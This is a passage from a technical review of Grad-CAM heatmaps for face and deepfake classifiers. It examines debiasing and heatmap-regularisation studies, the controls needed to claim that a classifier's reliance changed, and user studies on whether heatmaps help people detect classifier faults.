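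The researchers drew a rectangle around the tie area. Their measures included its share of the whole map and the average drop in its values after debiasing. These two measures can disagree. In the toy face, when fine-tuning cuts the eye weight, the mouth's share of the map rises from 25% to 57%, but the average drop at the mouth is zero. If the software scaled both maps before comparing them, the second measure would also show a rise, of about 0.42.

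One of the most successful methods was a form of adversarial fine-tuning, which penalises the classifier when a second network can predict from its output whether someone is wearing a tie. It achieved the best fairness score and reduced the heatmap values in the tie area, although the averaged heatmaps changed only modestly. The heatmaps moved most with two methods that suppress the network's internal representation of neckties. Both also improved fairness, which was not a training objective, but lowered accuracy. Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that improved fairness and a shift in saliency away from the tie tend to occur together, whichever of the two a method is designed to produce.

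The exception is the fifth method, which leaves the network alone and moves only the threshold above which a score counts as "smiling". Their fairness measure, equalized odds, is the larger of two gaps between people with and without ties. The first is the gap in the share of smiles detected, and the second is the gap in the share of unsmiling faces wrongly labelled as smiling. Suppose a network detects nine out of ten smiles on people without ties but only six out of ten on people with them, and three of the four it misses score just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold for people in ties closes the first gap. No weight, feature map or gradient changes, so every saliency map stays the same. Sztukiewicz and colleagues found that the threshold method had no effect on the maps but lowered accuracy, more so when the correlation in the training data was stronger.

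Changing the decision threshold gives some people a different label, but the heatmaps alone would not show this, and the fairness score alone would not show that the network still responds to ties. With some software, however, a new threshold can move a heatmap. Zhang and colleagues drew each map in their CelebA audit for whichever answer the network gave, so a face whose label flips from "no" to "yes" would get the opposite map, although the network is unchanged.

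None of the tests removed a tie from a photograph. In CelebA, people in ties are mostly men, so a network that had learned to associate men with not smiling could classify people in ties differently without using the tie. Darkening the tie area in the heatmap would not correct that difference.

### Maps from two different networks

Some papers compare heatmaps from two separately trained networks rather than from one network before and after a change. Even networks with the same design and training data can produce very different heatmaps, so the maps can't show that the proposed method caused the difference.

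*Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced ETF-Debias, which supplies the shortcut during training so that the network is less likely to learn it from the images. One of the paper's datasets contains faces, with age as the label and gender as the shortcut. During training, the classifier receives the features from each photograph and a fixed list of numbers that encodes the person's gender. At test time, it receives zeros in place of that list.

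When 5% of the training faces broke the link between age and gender, ETF-Debias correctly classified 94.0% of a test set without that link, compared with 78.9% for ordinary training. When only 0.5% broke the link, the figures were 73.6% and 53.3%. These figures are averages over three runs, and the differences are many times larger than the variation between runs. This is good evidence that the networks trained with ETF-Debias relied less on gender.

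The evidence for a change in "attention" is much weaker. It consists of CAM maps for a few example faces. The paper calls these maps "significantly rectified" on the grounds that the new network uses more of the face. But gender, like age, is visible all over a face, so a wider bright area is not obviously an improvement. The example faces also break the pattern, and the ordinary network often mislabels such faces. If each map explains the predicted label, many of the pairs of maps compare evidence for "young" with evidence for "old".

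Two deepfake detection papers from 2026 describe similar evidence in different terms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *AIFIND*, a detector that keeps learning new kinds of fakes without forgetting the old ones. During training, it matches images with short descriptions of visual flaws in particular parts of the face. The Grad-CAM maps for SUR-LID, an earlier detector, sometimes highlighted the background, while those for AIFIND concentrated on the eyes and mouth. The paper presents this as "validating that our linguistic supervision successfully directs visual attention to physically meaningful areas".

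That claim is about the effect of the text descriptions, so the right comparison is AIFIND with and without them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained reduced versions and measured AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random fake above a random real image. The average AUC was 0.969 for the full system, 0.952 without the training objective that predicts the type of flaw, and 0.948 without the module that feeds the text into the image encoder. The text therefore seems to help detection, but when they discuss the heatmaps, they compare AIFIND only with SUR-LID. It is also unclear why the eyes and mouth should be the right places to look, since the paper's list of regions with telltale flaws includes the jawline and the edge of the face.

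The paper also reports that the bright regions generally match the flaws that AIFIND detects. When the eyes are bright, for example, the probability of an eye-related flaw is high. This agreement is expected because the heatmap and the probability come from the same network. Covering the eyes and checking whether that probability falls would be more informative.

*COMPASS* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows maps for a single fake image. The map for a rival detector, EFFORT, highlighted clothing and background as well as the face, while the map for COMPASS concentrated on the middle of the face. The paper suggests that COMPASS may rely less on context, but adds that "Grad-CAM provides only qualitative evidence" and bases its argument on detection results. When both the source of the photographs and the type of manipulation were new, COMPASS had an average AUC of 0.829 and EFFORT 0.710.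 When the type of manipulation was relatively familiar, they were almost equal, at 0.921 and 0.920.

This caution is justified because both detectors are vision transformers, for which Grad-CAM is poorly suited, and because Grad-CAM tends to highlight the middle of a face whatever the task. Pasting the same face onto different backgrounds would test directly whether COMPASS depends less on context than EFFORT does.

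### Training a network to produce a better heatmap

In some studies, the heatmap moves because researchers trained the network to move it. *Directing DNNs Attention for Facial Attribution Classification using Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) started with an AlexNet, an older convolutional network, that detected lipstick in CelebA photographs. Its Grad-CAM maps were bright on the eyes and eyebrows as well as the mouth, presumably because people who wear lipstick often wear other make-up.

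In their system, a user marks the mouth on a drawing of a face, and the software finds the corresponding area in each photograph. It then fine-tunes the network with two objectives: to predict the label correctly, and to make the bright part of the heatmap match the marked area. If $G$ is the set of cells with a displayed value above 0.5 and $S$ is the set of cells in the marked area, the second objective is to minimise

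$$-\ln\left(\frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}\right)$$

The fraction is the same measure of overlap that Duong and colleagues used for gaze maps. It is 1 for a perfect match, which makes the penalty 0. For lipstick, the researchers weighted this penalty five times as heavily as the label objective. After one pass through the training images, the heatmaps were bright mainly on the mouth.

If a network is fine-tuned to produce heatmaps that highlight the mouth, and its heatmaps then do so, the training worked, but this is weak evidence that the network now relies on the mouth. A heatmap is informative when it reflects what the network does for reasons other than producing that heatmap. A network trained to produce a certain heatmap may learn to do so without changing what it relies on.

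On the toy face, cutting the eye weight to 0.5 leaves two bright cells, the left eye and the left mouth. The marked area is the two mouth cells, so one cell is in both sets and three are in at least one. The penalty is $-\ln(1/3)$, or about 1.10. Now suppose the toy network, like AlexNet, has a separate weight for every position. Fine-tuning could then change the eye channel's gradients to −0.5 in the bottom row and leave them at 0.5 in the top row. The eye channel is zero in the bottom row of this face, so the score is still 4, with 3 of that from the eyes. But the channel's average gradient is now zero, so Grad-CAM leaves the channel out and only the mouth lights up. The left mouth cell is the only one above 0.5, which lowers the penalty to $-\ln(1/2)$, or about 0.69. This is lower than the penalty for actually reducing the use of the eyes, even though the classifier treats this face exactly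 as before.

There is no evidence that AlexNet did this, but training on the heatmap doesn't prevent it. A ResNet could not do the same, because in its last layer all the cells of a channel have the same gradient. Its mouth cells could instead carry information from the eyes, since each cell can depend on most of the photograph.

Claims about a network trained this way therefore need evidence that was not part of the training objective. Yang, Wu and colleagues provide some by also testing the network on faces with the eyes hidden by sunglasses.

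| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.90% | 93.25% |
| Eyes hidden by sunglasses | 83.53% | 86.61% |
| Lipstick and heavy make-up | 98.06% | 98.31% |
| Lipstick without heavy make-up | 82.17% | 83.31% |

After fine-tuning, accuracy improved by three points when the eyes were hidden and by only a third of a point overall, as we would expect if the network had come to depend less on the eyes. But fine-tuning also included an extra round of ordinary training on the labels, and the researchers don't report the effect of that training alone.

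The last row is weaker evidence than it seems. Everyone in that group wears lipstick, so a network that predicted "yes" more often would also improve. The same problem affects the paper's most striking result, in which the accuracy of a network that detects high cheekbones rose from 47% to 61% on people who had them but weren't smiling. Its overall accuracy also rose, from 63.5% to 65.6%, so predicting "yes" more often may not be the whole explanation.

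The researchers also tried adding pictures of mouths to the original training images. The resulting network was 93.14% accurate, almost the same as with their own method, but they concluded from its heatmaps, which were bright outside the mouth, that it still had the bias. That comparison is unfair, since only one of the two networks had been trained to produce good heatmaps. The sunglasses test would have been a better comparison.

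### Better location without better faithfulness

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured whether heatmaps for brain-scan classifiers become more faithful when training moves them to the right place. They trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three types of tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients. Half of the networks had ordinary training, and the others had an additional objective that rewarded consistent heatmaps. For example, flipping a scan should flip its heatmap. Radiologists had outlined the tumour in every scan, but the training did not use these outlines.

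| Measure | Ordinary training | With heatmap objective |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest pixel inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of brightness inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Score for removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, but the three measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results on whether they now showed more accurately what influenced the output. The results for individual tumour types were also mixed. For meningiomas, the deletion score improved from 0.69 to 0.41, while the insertion score worsened from 0.96 to 0.90. Results varied enough between groups of patients that small differences mean little. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure and report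 location and faithfulness separately.

Their results don't show that the networks' reliance on the tumours stayed the same. Faithfulness scores measure how well a heatmap describes its own network. If the old and new maps described their networks equally well, a move towards the tumour could reflect a real change in what the networks used. The direct test would be to erase the tumour from each scan, using the existing outlines, and compare how much the outputs of the two kinds of network change.

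There is reason to doubt that the networks relied mainly on the tumours. Earlier work had shown that the rest of the scan can reveal the tumour type in this dataset. Both kinds of network identified pituitary tumours correctly more than 94% of the time, although the heatmap's brightest pixel was inside the tumour in only 7% of those scans with ordinary training and 13% with the additional objective.

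### Controls for a claim about changed reasoning

Researchers who want to claim that fine-tuning changed how a face classifier decides need at least four controls.

The first check is to compare unscaled maps drawn with the same colour scale. This would show whether the mouth became brighter or the eyes became darker. Fine-tuning can also raise or lower all the scores together, so it helps to report each region's share of the total.

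Repeating the fine-tuning with several random seeds shows how much the map moves by chance. Fine-tuned networks that start from the same weights will probably differ less than networks trained from scratch, but only repeated runs can show by how much.

It is just as important to do a comparison run with the same starting network, the same images and the same number of training steps, but without the intervention. If the researchers balanced the training data, the comparison run should use the same number of unbalanced images. Any further training is likely to move the heatmap somewhat, so the researchers can attribute only the difference between the two runs to the intervention.

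The last control is to run edited faces through the network before and after fine-tuning. Suppose removing lipstick lowers the score for "female" by an average of 1.0 before fine-tuning, by 0.9 after the comparison run and by 0.2 after the intervention. The effect of lipstick has fallen by 0.8, but it also fell by 0.1 in the comparison run, so the intervention accounts for 0.7. A second edit, such as shortening the hair, would show whether the network had become less sensitive to lipstick in particular or all its scores had shrunk.

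Edited faces of this kind establish a change in reliance. A claim about reasoning still needs further experiments to separate rival explanations.

None of the papers discussed here compares unscaled Grad-CAM maps, which is one of the four controls. The table shows which of the other three each paper reports.

| Study | Repeated runs | Comparison run | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues | None reported | Yes, the network trained on unbalanced images | No |
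| Yang, Wu and colleagues | None reported | Other training images, but no extra training without the heatmap objective | Yes, sunglasses |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues | Three, for accuracy | Yes, ordinary training | No |
| Sztukiewicz and colleagues | None reported | Other debiasing methods, but no plain fine-tuning | No |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | None reported | Reduced versions, for accuracy | Distorted images, but no edited features |
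| Yang, Shen and colleagues | Forty, for accuracy | A rival method | Distorted images, but no edited features |
| Akter and colleagues | Five groups of patients, one seed | Yes, ordinary training | Erased pixels, but not the tumour itself |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | None reported | Early, middle and late layers separately | Distorted images, but no edited features |

The lipstick study came closest to testing whether a classifier's reliance on part of a face had changed, because it hid the eyes both before and after fine-tuning. It mainly lacked one more round of ordinary training for comparison, which would have taken about six minutes on the researchers' computer.

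## Do heatmaps help people find a classifier's faults?

Heatmaps sometimes help people find a classifier's faults. In one large experiment, Grad-CAM helped people work out that a classifier relied on the background of a photograph. In other studies, people believed most of the wrong predictions that came with a heatmap, and gave fairly good ratings to face heatmaps that were bright only on the background. The results depend partly on where the fault lies in the picture and partly on what the researchers asked people to do.

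### The user studies in the Grad-CAM paper

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with online workers. In the first, 43 workers looked at visualisations of photographs that each contained exactly two kinds of object. Each visualisation showed the evidence for one of the two, and the workers had to say which. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Adding Grad-CAM helped, though guessing would give 50%.

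A worker can do well just by recognising the object that the visualisation shows most clearly. The task therefore tests whether the method separates two objects in different places, not whether the worker can tell that the network relied on the wrong part of an object.

In the second study, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, a less accurate network. They saw one visualisation from each network, made only from photographs that both had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16's average advantage was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

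Most of the workers' preference for VGG-16 was thus present without Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation depends very little on a network's learned weights, so the workers may have preferred VGG-16's pictures for reasons unrelated to what it had learned. Including an untrained VGG-16 would have tested this.

No one in either study was asked to find a fault. The workers in the second study only had to pick the better of two networks, whereas an auditor has to say whether a single network has a fault and what that fault is.

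### Would you sell this classifier?

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) used a task closer to an auditor's. Its 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's labels and one of three kinds of pixel map, none of which was Grad-CAM. They then rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

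Across the three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. The maps evidently raised doubts about the second network, and most participants said that the maps did not highlight what they had expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected networks with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong. A network that relies on a shortcut may label most test photographs correctly, so people would see few wrong labels to alert them to the fault.

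The hospital-tag paper by Adebayo and colleagues includes a larger study of this kind, with 200 people and a dog-breed classifier. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. In the group without a warning, the median rating of the flawed classifier was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, so the maps lowered people's trust only to the middle of the scale.

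The warning didn't help people who used the maps, whose median rating stayed at 3. The median fell to 2 only when people had the warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images. Like a counterfactual image, TCAV requires the auditor to name the suspected cue first.

### Heatmaps for wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM as one of four methods in a set of studies with 950 participants. The researchers used a classifier of bird species and one of ImageNet photographs, and hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the heatmaps. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its heatmap and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw heatmaps for four possible classes and had to pick both the correct class and the class the network had predicted.

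| Participants' answers with Grad-CAM | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the prediction correct | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Picked the network's prediction out of four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the bird classifier was wrong, people who saw its heatmaps identified the species it had chosen more than half the time, but they found the correct species only about as often as they would have by guessing. The heatmaps gave them almost no information about whether the classifier was right.

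Kim and colleagues attribute the first row to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. This is plausible, but some participants may answer "correct" whenever they are in doubt. The study had no comparison group without heatmaps, because people without class names or heatmaps would have had no basis for an answer. Participants' confidence was also nearly unrelated to how well the heatmap covered the object, so bad placement did little to lower it.

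Participants still valued the explanations. Across all four methods, they wanted a network without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### A shortcut that people found

The best evidence in Grad-CAM's favour comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), in which 1,150 participants tried to learn how a network decides. Each person studied 15 photographs with the network's answers, in three sessions of five, and some also saw heatmaps. After each session, they predicted the network's answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps, so nobody could infer the answer from a heatmap.

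The three tasks involved a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, one that sorted leaves into two plant families, and one that often confused two species of fox. The table gives the share of correct predictions after the last session.

| Task | No heatmaps | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 84.1% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 54.1% |

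Grad-CAM was the best of six methods on photographs of huskies and wolves. Another group saw maps unrelated to the network and scored only 61.4%, so the benefit came from what the heatmaps showed rather than from having an extra image to look at. The network was wrong on half of the photographs, which must have made it easier to see that its answer did not depend on the animal. An auditor of an accurate classifier would see far fewer errors.

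Grad-CAM's advantage on the leaves was too small to be statistically clear, and no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because the maps show where to look but not what matters there, which is little help when both foxes have similar ears. In support, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. With only three tasks, though, other differences between them could explain the pattern. If the explanation is right, heatmaps would be little help with a face classifier that relies on lipstick, which is like the fox classifier. They would help more with one that relies on a studio backdrop, which is like the husky classifier.

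The quality testers in *Debugging Tests* also faced a background shortcut and were less successful, perhaps partly because of their maps. In the husky task, people with plain gradient maps, one of the kinds the testers used, scored 73.3%. The testers were also asked a different question, whether they would recommend the network, and someone could be unsure about that even after understanding that it uses the background.

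Colin and colleagues also compared usefulness with deletion scores. Methods with better scores were not more useful to people, and may have been slightly less so. An auditor therefore can't assume that reviewers will understand the most faithful map best.

### Faulty maps of faces

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Some participants also saw a network's estimate, with or without a pixel map made by Integrated Gradients. The estimates always came from the same network, but the maps differed between groups. One group saw that network's own maps, which were brightest around the eyes. Another saw maps from a second network, trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. These maps often marked the background as well as the face. A third saw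 random blobs near the edge of the picture.

| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the maps, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 10.0 | |
| Face and estimate | 8.4 | |
| Face, estimate and the network's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Face, estimate and map from the network with the shortcut | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Face, estimate and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The age estimates made people more accurate, but the maps made no significant difference. Faulty maps also didn't significantly change how closely people followed the estimates. Some participants noticed the problem. One wrote that the network "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but accepted its estimates because the ages sounded about right.

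People were sensible to follow the network's estimates, which were more accurate than guesses people made alone. The study also can't rule out that random maps had a moderate effect, moving guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the estimates. Still, reviewers like these would have given a company little warning of a problem. Switching to Grad-CAM might not change that, because the random maps were already smooth blobs like Grad-CAM's.

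### Deepfakes

People who review a dog-breed or age classifier can compare its answer with their own, but this is much harder with deepfakes. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of deepfake faces and concludes that untrained people often do little better than chance on high-quality fakes. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 participants judged videos from two collections. They were right 63.30% of the time at first viewing on one collection, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 or 13 percentage points on both. Reviewers who can't check the label have to rely more on the explanation, so a misleading one can do more harm.

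Recent deepfake studies have mostly measured whether people like an explanation. In *LayLens* (2025), 15 participants examined ten manipulated images with simplified explanations, and 80% said this improved their confidence in detecting deepfakes. Since every image was manipulated, the study could not show whether participants had become better at telling fakes from real photographs. Raters in *XPlainVerse* (2026) preferred the benchmark's detailed explanations to human ones in 61.8% of comparisons. Neither result shows whether an explanation would help someone notice that a detector is faulty. To test this, researchers could give people heatmaps from a sound detector and from one with a planted shortcut, and ask which detector they would reject.

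### When better maps helped

Blurring a photograph can move a heatmap to the wrong object, for example from a fish to the man beside it. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) trained a network to correct this by matching its heatmap for a blurred photograph to an ordinary network's Grad-CAM heatmap for the sharp version.

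They then asked 155 people to identify the objects in photographs, using a suggested label and a heatmap. With mild blur, people got 18.2% of photographs wrong with the ordinary maps and 9.5% with the corrected ones. With no blur, nearly everyone was right whichever map they saw, and with heavy blur the corrected maps did not improve accuracy. A well-placed heatmap can therefore help a person check an answer when the picture is hard to read but still contains enough information.

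This helps someone trying to recognise a fish, but an auditor needs to find the network's faults. The paper acknowledges that the ordinary network's misplaced maps truly reflect how that network works, so the bright patch on the man is the fault an auditor should find. In a separate study, 32 people rated the corrected maps as better representations of the labels, but those ratings also measure agreement with what people expect. The paper warns that someone could use similar training to make an unfair model's explanations look fair.

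### From a bright patch to a wrong conclusion

An auditor who expects the eyes to matter has little reason to look further once the heatmap is bright there. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a heatmap of a fake face that was bright on "semantically important regions such as the mouth and eyes". It also reports that in 82% of correctly classified fakes, either Grad-CAM or a second kind of map overlapped the manipulated area. That figure excludes the fakes the detector missed and the real faces it classified as fake, which are the cases most likely to reveal a fault.

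None of the user studies above measured when auditors stop looking, but two participants in the blur study show how expectations can mislead. One thought a misplaced heatmap made the picture clearer, then saw the sharp photograph and admitted the bright area was "in the wrong spot". Another rejected a well-placed heatmap until the sharp photograph showed a dog. Both could correct themselves because the researchers showed them the answer, but an auditor has to find it by testing the classifier.

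The choice of examples can also mislead. In Tong and Kagal's doctor and nurse experiment, 38 of the biased classifier's 200 heatmaps looked biased, compared with 32 of 200 for the balanced classifier. If an auditor printed four random heatmaps from each, the chance that none looked biased would be about 43% for the biased classifier and 50% for the balanced one. An auditor who chose which heatmaps to print could make either classifier look biased or fair.

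The two classifiers differed much more in their errors. The prediction was wrong for 19 of the first classifier's 38 suspicious heatmaps and 7 of the second's 32.

This can happen without any intent to deceive, because researchers naturally print their clearest examples. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (2026) discusses the heatmaps of four pairs of images and suggests from them that clearer evidence supports more confident predictions. The three with confidence above 98% had concentrated bright areas, and the one with 62.3% confidence had a more scattered pattern. Comparing confidence with how scattered the heatmap is for every test image would show whether the relationship holds beyond these four pairs.

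Even with a fair sample, the auditor has to decide what a bright patch means, and a blurred patch can be explained in many ways. Tong and Kagal also trained a classifier to tell basketball players from volleyball players, using data in which red jerseys were more common in basketball. Most of its heatmaps were bright on the jersey and shorts. Tong and Kagal point out that most people would see nothing wrong with this unless they already suspected that the classifier relied on jersey colour, whereas a heatmap that was bright on the face would look like bias. They also expect viewers to miss faults that affect the whole picture, such as poor image quality, because people look for an object to explain the bright area.

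A participant in the blur study told a story of this kind about a bright patch, writing "that's the exact spot where someone would hold a french horn". The story was right because the label was. But the participant had based it on both the label and the patch, and could have written an equally good story for a wrong label.

### What NIST asks of an explanation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. One of them, explanation accuracy, is that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the process that led to it. A Grad-CAM heatmap from the last layer of a standard ResNet partly meets this principle, because it correctly shows which cells raised the score in the final step. It would not support the claim that a classifier classified someone as female because of her lipstick. In networks that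 flatten their last feature maps, the heatmap may even show the wrong cells.

Good ratings from users don't show that a heatmap reflects what the classifier relies on. They bear on a separate NIST principle, that explanations should be meaningful to the people who receive them. Chu and colleagues' participants gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 to maps that had no connection with the network.
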